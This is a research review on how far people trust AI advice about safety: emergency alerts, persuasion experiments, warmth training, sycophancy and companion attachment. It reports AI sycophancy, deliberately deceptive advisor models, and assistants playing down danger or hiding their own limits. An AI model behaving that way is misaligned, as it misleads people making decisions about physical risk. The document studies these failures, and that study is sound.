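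Vague instructions can lead to deaths. In early 2018, before a mudslide in Montecito, California, the county told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave. Most of them should have left immediately, but many took the notice as optional, and others didn't want to evacuate again so soon after a wildfire. The mudslide killed 23 people. The wording was probably not the only cause, but the word "voluntary" made it clear that residents had a choice without indicating how dangerous it was to stay.

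Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, showed Grist how an AI model might improve an alert about flooding on the San Juan River in New Mexico. The original began, "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." It added that a park was open for people, pets and RVs, but left out who sent the alert, which area was flooded and who had to leave.

The AI version included the county's name as the sender, instructions to leave for higher ground and not to walk or drive through floodwater, and a placeholder for a source of updates. These changes match what Sutton looks for in a good alert: who is sending it, where the danger is, who must act, what they should do and where they can learn more. But the new version dropped the mention of RVs.

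EM1, the company behind the model, trained it on Sutton's research, so her approval is not an independent test. EM1's executives claim the model already writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. About a hundred agencies and school districts use the company's software, but none lets it send weather alerts automatically. Grist doesn't report any test of whether residents would respond faster to the new version.

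A well-worded warning can still get the facts wrong. After Hurricane Isaias came ashore in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of strong winds might threaten the coast. He had made it with a chatbot to draw attention to the local risk. "It did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," said Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety and had heard about the graphic from a meteorologist.

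EM1's model avoided this mistake in the flood alert by leaving marked blanks for an official to fill in where the original had not given the flooded location or the evacuation area. A chatbot that guessed these details could have produced a more polished alert that sent people towards the water.

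## How users learn whether the advice is good

Even if an answer's wording is a poor guide to whether it is right, a user can judge the assistant by its record, as people judge a mechanic or a weather forecaster. To do this, the user has to use the assistant repeatedly and find out afterwards which answers were right. Experiments suggest that people adjust their trust when they get this feedback and hardly adjust it otherwise, but users of safety advice seldom get much of it.

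### Five conversations with an advisor

The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Each question had two possible answers, and participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

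Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

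Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the advisor's answer on the fifth question, grouped by the advisor's record on the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
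| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, LLM advisor (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed an LLM with a good record much more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. The third assigned feedback at random, which removed that doubt. It had 420 participants, but 217 saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

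On the fifth question of the third experiment, the participants had been right and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. So 67 percent of the people who had learned that their advisor was reliable let it talk them out of a correct answer. They knew from feedback how often the advisor was right, but that didn't help them recognise that it was wrong this time.

A bad record also had less effect than it should have. In the first experiment, 61 percent of people adopted the advisor's answer to a fifth question after seeing it get all four previous questions wrong. Jones and colleagues had picked a fifth question on which each person was very unsure, so they estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

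### Trust before any record

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Over all five questions, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. The difference was already there on the first question, when 83 percent of people who disagreed with the LLM adopted its answer, compared with 50 percent of those who disagreed with the human.

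Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Four correct answers in a row raised the share of people who followed the LLM only from 83 to 90 percent, which was not a significant change. A fairer comparison, adjusted for how often the advisor argued for the truth, showed a rise from 74 to 90 percent, so a good record may increase trust. Even so, most people followed the LLM before they had any evidence about it.

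This doesn't show that people prefer an advisor because it is a machine. Nobody told the participants whether their advisor was human, although 94 percent of those talking to the LLM guessed correctly. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and used far more mathematics. About half the time, the human advisors also had to defend an answer they had themselves rejected. In the third experiment, the one-line hints labelled "LLM Assistant" persuaded only 17 percent of people on the last question, compared with 42 percent for conversations, so the arguments seem to have persuaded people more than the label did.

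### Confidence and flattery

People were much harder to persuade when they were confident beforehand. In the first two experiments, the last question was one on which each participant had little confidence, and the LLM persuaded them 84 percent of the time. In the third, it was the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the persuasion rate for conversations fell to 42 percent.

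Confidence also affected whether true answers were more persuasive than false ones. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they estimated that someone who was 50 percent confident was about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. At 90 percent confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. A user's own knowledge can therefore protect against bad advice, but mainly on subjects the user feels sure about, and people tend to ask an assistant about subjects they feel less sure about. Even when participants were at least 90 percent confident in an answer, they were wrong 45 percent of the time.

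People without feedback did resist some of the bad advice. In the third experiment's early conversations, when the LLM disagreed with them, they adopted 81 percent of its true answers and only 48 percent of its false ones. Yet people whose advisor had been wrong four times were no warier of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. A hiker might likewise correct an assistant that puts a campsite on the wrong side of a lake, then accept its estimate of the avalanche danger.

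The researchers also had an LLM label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. When the advisor flattered the participant in its first message, the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, and showing that flattery causes persuasion would require assigning it at random. Persuasion also doesn't depend on flattery. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and people still ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 percent of the time.

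### What a hundred safe trips can show

In these experiments, feedback came within minutes and left no doubt about who was right. Jones and colleagues point out that everyday feedback is often late, and that an outcome may have many causes besides the advice. Safety advice is even harder to judge because accidents are rare, so a bad decision usually ends well. The local hiker with a 2 percent action threshold makes a bad decision if she sets out when the chance of a storm is 5 percent, but 19 times out of 20 there is no storm.

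A short calculation shows how little a run of safe trips can establish. Suppose a user has made n trips on an assistant's advice without harm, and the risk of harm on each trip is p. If the risk is the same every time and the trips are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *95 percent upper bound* on the risk is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

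Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 trips without harm, the upper bound on the risk per trip is about 3 percent. The user can't conclude that the risk is below 2 percent, because a 2 percent risk would produce 100 harmless trips in a row 13 percent of the time. The next table gives the number of harmless trips in a row needed to rule out various levels of risk.

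| Risk per trip | Harmless trips needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (a storm on an average day in the earlier example) | 60 |
| 2% (the local hiker's threshold) | 150 |
| 0.5% (the threshold of the man with a heart condition) | 600 |
| 0.2% (one incident per 500 climbers, as on Mount Shasta in 2025) | 1,500 |

A man who hiked every weekend would need more than eleven years to make 600 trips, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

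Even learning which of two assistants is better is hard. In the cost-loss example, the chance of a storm after no warning was 1.2 percent with an assistant that checked the weather every day and 3.2 percent with one that checked it on half the days. If a user makes 50 trips without a warning, the chance of meeting no storm on any of them is 56 percent with the better assistant and 20 percent with the worse one. Fifty trips without a storm are nearly three times as likely with the better assistant, which is useful evidence but far from proof. A storm on the next trip without a warning would be nearly three times as likely with the worse assistant, so it would cancel almost all of that evidence.

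Warnings are even harder to learn from, because a user who stays home after a storm warning may never find out whether the storm came.

A hiker learns faster from predictions she can check on every trip. If an assistant forecasts the summit temperature, the wind or the hours needed for the climb, she can check several results a day. She may also be able to recognise a bad source from its numbers before the outcome is known. Jones and colleagues describe older experiments in which people learned to tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback when the advice was an estimated date. For example, someone can recognise that an advisor who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 is unreliable without being told the correct year. Similarly, a hiker who reads that a climb takes eight hours can compare that figure with her own pace by mid-morning. But as Magnus found with ChatGPT, a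 good record on one subject, such as walking times, is weak evidence of reliability on another, such as lightning.

### Aversion, appreciation and complacency

Earlier findings on computer advice seem to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people wrongly avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Research on machinery also describes *automation complacency*, the habit of not checking a system because it has usually worked, as happened on the Royal Majesty. Complacency is closely related to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*).

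Whether people have seen the system fail could explain these findings. They begin with a favourable view of it, which looks like appreciation. If they see no failures, they check it less and less. Zhang, in a thesis based partly on experiments with lay users, found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI after repeated interactions and in difficult decisions. If they do see a failure, they may stop using the system altogether. That might be why nine of the eleven pilots with a chatbot in the flight simulator did not use it after their first crash, though they may have been too busy.

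Jones and colleagues' experiments support the first part of this account and some of the last. Trust was high at the start and fell after confirmed mistakes, much further for the LLM than for human advisors. People followed the LLM's advice 90 percent of the time when it had always been right, and 55 percent of the time when it had been right only half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. One explanation Jones and colleagues offer is that people expect a machine to behave consistently, so they treat its past mistakes as a better guide to its next answer than they would a person's.

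People were right to trust the advisor less, because one that is right half the time on questions with two answers is no better than a coin flip. This differs somewhat from the algorithm aversion in the 2015 paper, where people turned away from algorithms they should have kept using. The LLM's mistakes also didn't make it less persuasive than a person with the same record. No single experiment has followed the same users from early trust through complacency to a visible failure, so this way of reconciling the findings is still a reasonable guess.

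A sharp loss of trust after one bad outcome can be reasonable, rather than an overreaction, if one storm carries as much information as 50 quiet trips. But even with the better of the two assistants, about half of all users would meet at least one storm in 60 trips for which it gave no warning. The mistake may be to respond by going back to judging the sky for oneself. A user who does this gains nothing unless he misses fewer storms than the assistant did. Before giving up the assistant, he should ask what he would rely on instead and how good that source's record is.

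### More confidence, with a step missing

Using an assistant can also change people's metacognition, which is their assessment of their own thinking, including how likely they are to be right. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked people to plan four events, including a weekend camping trip. In the first study, 200 American adults could choose whether to see advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had removed one key step from each of its answers. They offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each event, so participants had a reason to look for gaps.

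People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without advice. Seeing the advice made people more confident in both the AI system and themselves.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the advice itself probably caused the rise in confidence. The finding about missed information is weaker evidence of cause, because people who choose to ask for help may differ from those who don't. Still, the two results together suggest how someone could get a long packing list from an assistant, mistake its detail for completeness, and trust the plan more than before even though an item is missing. On a real camping trip, they might not notice that the headlamps are missing until after dark.

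### Quiz questions and real decisions

One objection is that none of these tasks is much like deciding whether to turn back on a mountain. After reviewing recent studies of how people rely on AI advice, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that the field largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Twenty used lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. In almost half, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. The review also found that few studies looked at how reliance develops over time, which a user of safety advice would want to know.

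The experiments by Jones and colleagues have several of these weaknesses. Most participants were students, they earned nothing extra for being right, and all five conversations took place in one session. The advisor was also trying to persuade them and always disagreed on the question that counted, whereas a commercial assistant usually errs by accident and often agrees with the user. The 48 percent figure should therefore not be used to estimate how often hikers follow bad advice.

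Higher stakes might make people more careful. In their review, Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little was at stake. But a beginner may not realise how high the stakes are, and Raees and Papangelis also note that people without expertise rely more on AI as a task gets harder.

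Skill and motivation alone don't seem to be enough for people to judge well when to rely on an AI system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a quiz competition in which 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI systems. Over 24 matches, the players made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI system's suggestion. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone, but the players still made poor choices about when to use the AI, and sometimes relied on it too little.

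Participants with feedback received a prompt and certain answer after every conversation, which no hiker gets. If they still followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times, a few uneventful weekends would probably not teach hikers more. Most users do get some feedback, such as a ranger's remark or a forecast that was plainly wrong, but Jones and colleagues did not test such partial signals.

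A more realistic study could follow hikers through a season and compare each answer they received with the actual weather. It would also need to record what each hiker planned to do before asking. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review mainly judged whether people's final decisions were right. That measure would count a hiker as having relied appropriately on the assistant's warning even if she had already decided to stay at home.

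## What a warm or personal relationship changes

A user who knows little about an assistant's record may still trust it because it is friendly and remembers his bad knee. Warmth could make the assistant's answers less accurate and also make him less likely to notice the mistakes. Suppose a neutral assistant gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and the user catches four and misses six. If a warmer version gives 17 wrong answers and he still catches 40 percent, he misses about ten. If he catches only 20 percent, he misses about 14.

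A developer can test for the first effect using the model alone, but testing for the second requires experiments on people. The evidence for the second effect is also less consistent.

### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the first effect on five models, from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to include more empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping each reply's meaning and facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies to produce a warm version.

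The researchers asked the original and warm versions trivia questions, questions about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions reworded to be about a relative. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

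The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average was 7.4 points, so that range presumably describes particular models and conditions. The increase also depended on what else the user's message contained.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
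| A wrong belief | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Expressing closeness to the model, as users of an AI companion might often do, did not significantly change the gap. Neither did saying how much was at stake.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example of the difference. When a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents supported the idea. It also said there was no definitive proof, but its answer could easily lead a reader to believe he escaped.

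### How the controls isolate warmth

Retraining can damage a model whatever the new style is. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the five models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If the conversations or the retraining had caused the errors, these cold models should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower, and they made consistently fewer errors than the warm models.

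The cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. The comparison is also less exact for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version at a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less. They used the same settings for the warm and cold versions of the other two models.

Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They therefore seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation, a problem that a developer who ran only the standard tests could miss.

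Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three original models to be warm, without retraining them. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, although one model lost up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

These results don't measure the accuracy of commercial companions such as Replika or Character.AI. Companions may make fewer errors than the models in the study, because their developers may use more elaborate training that also rewards accuracy, and real users may seldom combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. They could also do worse, because the study's models learned from ordinary conversations instead of intimate ones. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. The study still gives developers a strong reason to retest a warm model after changing its personality.

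### Agreeing with a hiker who wants to go on

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Warm models in the study were about 40 percent more likely than the original models to affirm a user's wrong belief, but the originals also made more mistakes when the user stated a wrong belief.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested tutors built on GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 by having a student push back. The tutors gave way in 14.1 percent of 4,529 replies. When people checked 98 replies that two automated judges had both passed, they found sycophancy in ten, so the true rate may be higher.

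In the storm example, an assistant that drops warnings to agree with the hiker makes its reassurances less safe to rely on. Of the 125 afternoons on which clouds build over the ridge, 30 end in a storm. Suppose the assistant warns on 24 of those and on 20 of the 95 dry ones. When it reassures the hiker instead, the chance of a storm is 6 in 81, or 7 percent. If the hiker always adds "I think it'll hold off until evening", and the assistant drops one warning in four to agree with him, the chance of a storm after a reassurance rises to 12 in 92, or 13 percent. At the tutors' rate of about one in seven, it would still rise to 11 percent.

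The visitor who flew in for the trip, with an action threshold of 8 percent, could rely on the first assistant's reassurance but not on the second's. Sycophancy towards a user who wants to go makes "it's fine" less reliable, but "turn back" is as reliable as before, since a storm still follows 55 percent of the warnings. The effect is reversed for a nervous passenger who hopes to hear that she should drive instead of fly, so she should doubt the assistant's warnings rather than its reassurances.

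A user can reduce the problem by asking about the weather before saying what he hopes or expects. This is harder with an AI companion, because it may already know how much he wants to reach the summit.

Developers have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in place. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who asked for advice about personal conflicts trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became less willing to repair the conflict. But OpenAI withdrew a personality update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of concerns about sycophancy, so public criticism can outweigh those ratings.

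### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

The best evidence on how a relationship affects the user comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experience or showing interest in the user.

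The researchers produced them with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers. Adding more of it to the model's internal activity made the model behave more like a friend, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

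Each week, participants answered questions about their attachment on scales from 0 to 100. The next table compares people who used relationship-seeking versions with those who used relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

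Reliance here included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions, using its information and acting on its advice. The 2.7-point difference is small, especially since the comparison is with deliberately cold models rather than ordinary ones. The topic mattered about three times as much. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The model's memory of past conversations mostly made no detectable difference.

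Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, but this advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month, while participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew. They did not find these versions more helpful. A user can therefore become more attached to an assistant without thinking its help has improved.

Because people may report their feelings inaccurately, Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four percent did, and they had reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't. But relationship-seeking models did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones. The rate was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and rose again with the coldest one. A goodbye is also evidence of attachment or politeness, and only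 weak evidence of whether someone would follow the model's advice about safety.

### An experiment in which warmth made no difference

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether to follow a group of experts' recommendation to approve a budget for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants decided again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

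Some participants had a neutral assistant and others had a warm one that used greetings, praise and emojis. For half of each group, the assistant also related its points to the person's job, studies or hobbies. Every version used the same arguments, so any difference in results had to come from how people responded to the assistant's style, not from the accuracy of its advice.

Across the four groups, 38 to 44 percent of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54 to 60 percent of those who had approved it at first. Neither warmth nor personal explanations had a detectable effect on these decisions. With only one of them, the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the plain assistant did. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain one.

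No group reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. There was also no correct answer, so the switches show influence but not necessarily over-reliance. Still, most of the people who had first accepted the experts' advice reversed their decision after hearing a one-sided case, even from a plain assistant.

### Why the two results differ

The length of the relationship may explain part of the difference. People finished the flood-barrier study in about 12 minutes, while Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to a model over a month. In their second experiment, 1,506 people talked to a model only once, and its relationship-seeking had no detectable effect a month later on their desire for AI companionship in future. In the month-long experiment, relationship-seeking raised that desire by 5.8 points. This supports the idea that attachment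 takes repeated contact, though wanting a companion is different from following its advice.

The measures also differ. Someone who likes a model may say they rely on it more without changing any particular decision, and a yes-or-no choice may not detect a small change in trust. With about 200 people for each tone, the flood-barrier experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points in how many switched.

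The two experiments also did not vary warmth to the same degree. A few emojis create much less warmth than a month of jokes and confidences, and participants already rated the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth. Participants also had nothing at stake, because the flood was in a fictional city.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that warmth can affect people's answers even in a single session. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a warm or neutral chatbot that got three right and three wrong. They could check anything online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, but tone did not affect how much they checked or their overall accuracy. Whether they checked depended mainly on their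 existing attitudes, and some never did.

The researchers suspect that warmth matters most when people are unsure, as beginners on a mountain usually are. This is a plausible way to reconcile their results, but neither experiment varied uncertainty to test it. So far there is good evidence that a friendly model increases attachment over several weeks, but only weak evidence that it makes users much more likely to follow bad advice.

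### Parasocial trust

Researchers call a one-sided bond with a celebrity or a fictional character *parasocial*, and many now apply the word to bonds with chatbots. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such bonds in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They left out conversations that were only role-play.

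In 22 of the conversations, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a total of 201 instances of *parasocial trust*, which they define as treating the AI's advice or judgement as a credible source of personally relevant guidance. In 13 conversations, users went further and gave the companion authority over their feelings or important personal decisions, which the researchers call *emotional deference*. One woman told her companion that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and everything went badly.

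The definition of parasocial trust is so broad that it arguably covers a hiker who asks an unfamiliar chatbot whether to turn back and takes its advice, even if the hiker feels no bond with it. The count therefore shows that people bring personal decisions to companions, but it can't show that affection made them believe the answers.

Nguyen and colleagues identified harm linked to the AI relationship in 12 of the conversations, most often negative emotions or dependency. They stress that the harm occurred alongside these behaviours and that the study can't establish what caused it. People who donate their conversations may also differ from those who don't. Most of the advice concerned relationships and personal life, though one companion encouraged a user to see a doctor if her health got worse. If the companion's warmth made her more likely to trust that advice, it may have made her safer.

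For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chats and interviews from 24 people who regularly sought emotional support from AI. Participants came to trust the AI more as they grew familiar with it and its replies became more personal. Its positive, personal language also seemed to make it harder for them to remember that they were talking to a machine. The sample included only frequent users, so it left out people who had tried AI support and distrusted it.

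### The fact a user might otherwise hide

Warmth could also improve advice by making users more willing to talk. A hiker may not want to admit that he is frightened, has been drinking or stopped taking his heart medication, and any of these could change the right advice. Participants in Volpato and colleagues' study said they had fewer social and privacy worries with AI than with other people.

In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all interviewees said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, including details of grief and trauma, though some became suspicious when kind words seemed to replace actual help. One interviewee warned that it was easy to give away medical history by accident when caught up in a conversation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes the same risk, but uses "parasocial trust" in a different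 sense, to mean the feeling of privacy that leads people to reveal sensitive health information.

Experiments show a smaller effect than the interviews suggest. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking raised comfort with sharing by only 2.5 points, perhaps because comfort was already high, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared robots that showed different amounts of active listening. One statistical test found no significant difference in what people disclosed, and another found small, barely significant increases in disclosure of information and feelings.

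None of these studies measured whether people disclosed the fact that mattered for a decision. A friendly tone also can't help users who leave out a symptom because they don't know it is important, but asking about it directly can.

The earlier triage example gives a rough idea of how much more users would have to disclose to a warmer assistant to make up for lower accuracy. The original assistant was right 90 percent of the time with all the facts, 50 percent with an important one missing, and 78 percent overall. Suppose a warmer version loses 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in both situations, as the retrained models did on average. For its advice to be equally good, the share of conversations with a missing fact would have to fall from 30 percent to about 11 percent. If the developer could make the assistant warmer without losing accuracy, any extra disclosure would improve its advice.

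Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but did not test whether this preserves accuracy.

### From conversations to physical safety

None of these experiments measured whether a person set out, turned back or went to hospital. The warm-model study came closest by testing medical questions, where errors could harm someone, but no patient acted on the answers. The evidence about effects on users is even further from real decisions on a mountain, because it comes from quiz answers, a fictional budget and questionnaires.

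The first effect may also depend on where the answer comes from. Warmth training reduced accuracy when models answered from what they had learned, but an assistant that retrieves an official storm warning can rely on its text instead. It could still play down the danger to avoid upsetting a disappointed hiker, as some of Stormwise's replies did without any warmth training. We won't know whether a warmer model would do this more often until somebody replays the same alerts with warm and neutral versions of the same model.

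Testing the effect on the user would take longer. Researchers could give people a warm or neutral assistant for several weeks, then have both versions give the same forecast, sometimes a wrong one, before a simulated hike. If the warm assistant's users kept hiking more often than the others after clouds began to build, the relationship would have made them less safe.

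## How an assistant should answer "is it safe?"

People already ask assistants about storms and flights, so developers have to choose how their models answer before anyone has run such an experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty, risky choices, dependence on the assistant and threats to life.

### What the developers ask for

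According to its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It expects its models to make mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, and lists ways to limit the damage. These include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. It also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information".

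OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, an assistant that can't see live weather alerts should tell a hiker so, and the hiker's assumption that "the storm will hold off until evening" may be an unsupported premise.

Anthropic set out similar aims in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. It wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, but it counts needless caveats as a failing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

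The two companies differ most in how they organise their guidance. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, while context alone can override a "guideline". Anthropic sets a few absolute limits and otherwise explains its reasons, leaving Claude to weigh them.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how firmly they require a model to express uncertainty. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, OpenAI's rule on expressing uncertainty was a guideline. A hiker who asked for a plain yes or no might therefore have received one without mention of the odds. Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty, which it describes as close to an absolute rule. Claude can still answer briefly, but it shouldn't sound surer than it is.

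OpenAI is stricter about dependence. In October 2025 it added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic asks whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant. A hiker who has an assistant read her the official forecast every morning probably would, but someone who can't board a plane without asking it six times whether the flight is safe might not.

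When a life is at risk, Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information or direct people to emergency services, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule that its models should try to prevent imminent real-world harm.

### Stated aims and tested behaviour

Neither company claims that its models always behave this way. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target. Anthropic says that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the constitution in every respect.

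Some of the tests already described show the gap. In Fadurudeen's replay, Claude usually didn't disclose that it lacked live weather alerts. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. The rules on uncertainty should prevent both failures, although the researchers weren't testing compliance with either document and both systems had to answer in a restrictive format.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI found that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 percent. The figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews, and cover sensitive conversations, such as those showing emotional reliance. They are relative reductions, so 80 percent could mean a fall from 50 percent of responses to 10 percent, or from 5 percent to 1 percent. They also don't measure how often users acted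 on the remaining bad answers.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A developer could also try to change how people use an answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested assistants that adapted their behaviour to how much the user trusted them.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. They gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options. In the other, doctors diagnosed invented patients from a list of four conditions. Each experimental group had 30 people in the science task or 20 doctors in the diagnosis task.

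Trust affected how much doctors relied on the system, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when their trust was higher.

The researchers then had the system give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Across the tasks, users rejected correct advice 13 to 31 percent less often at low trust when given supporting reasons, and accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 percent less often at high trust when given opposing reasons. Showing the same kind of explanation every time was less useful, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

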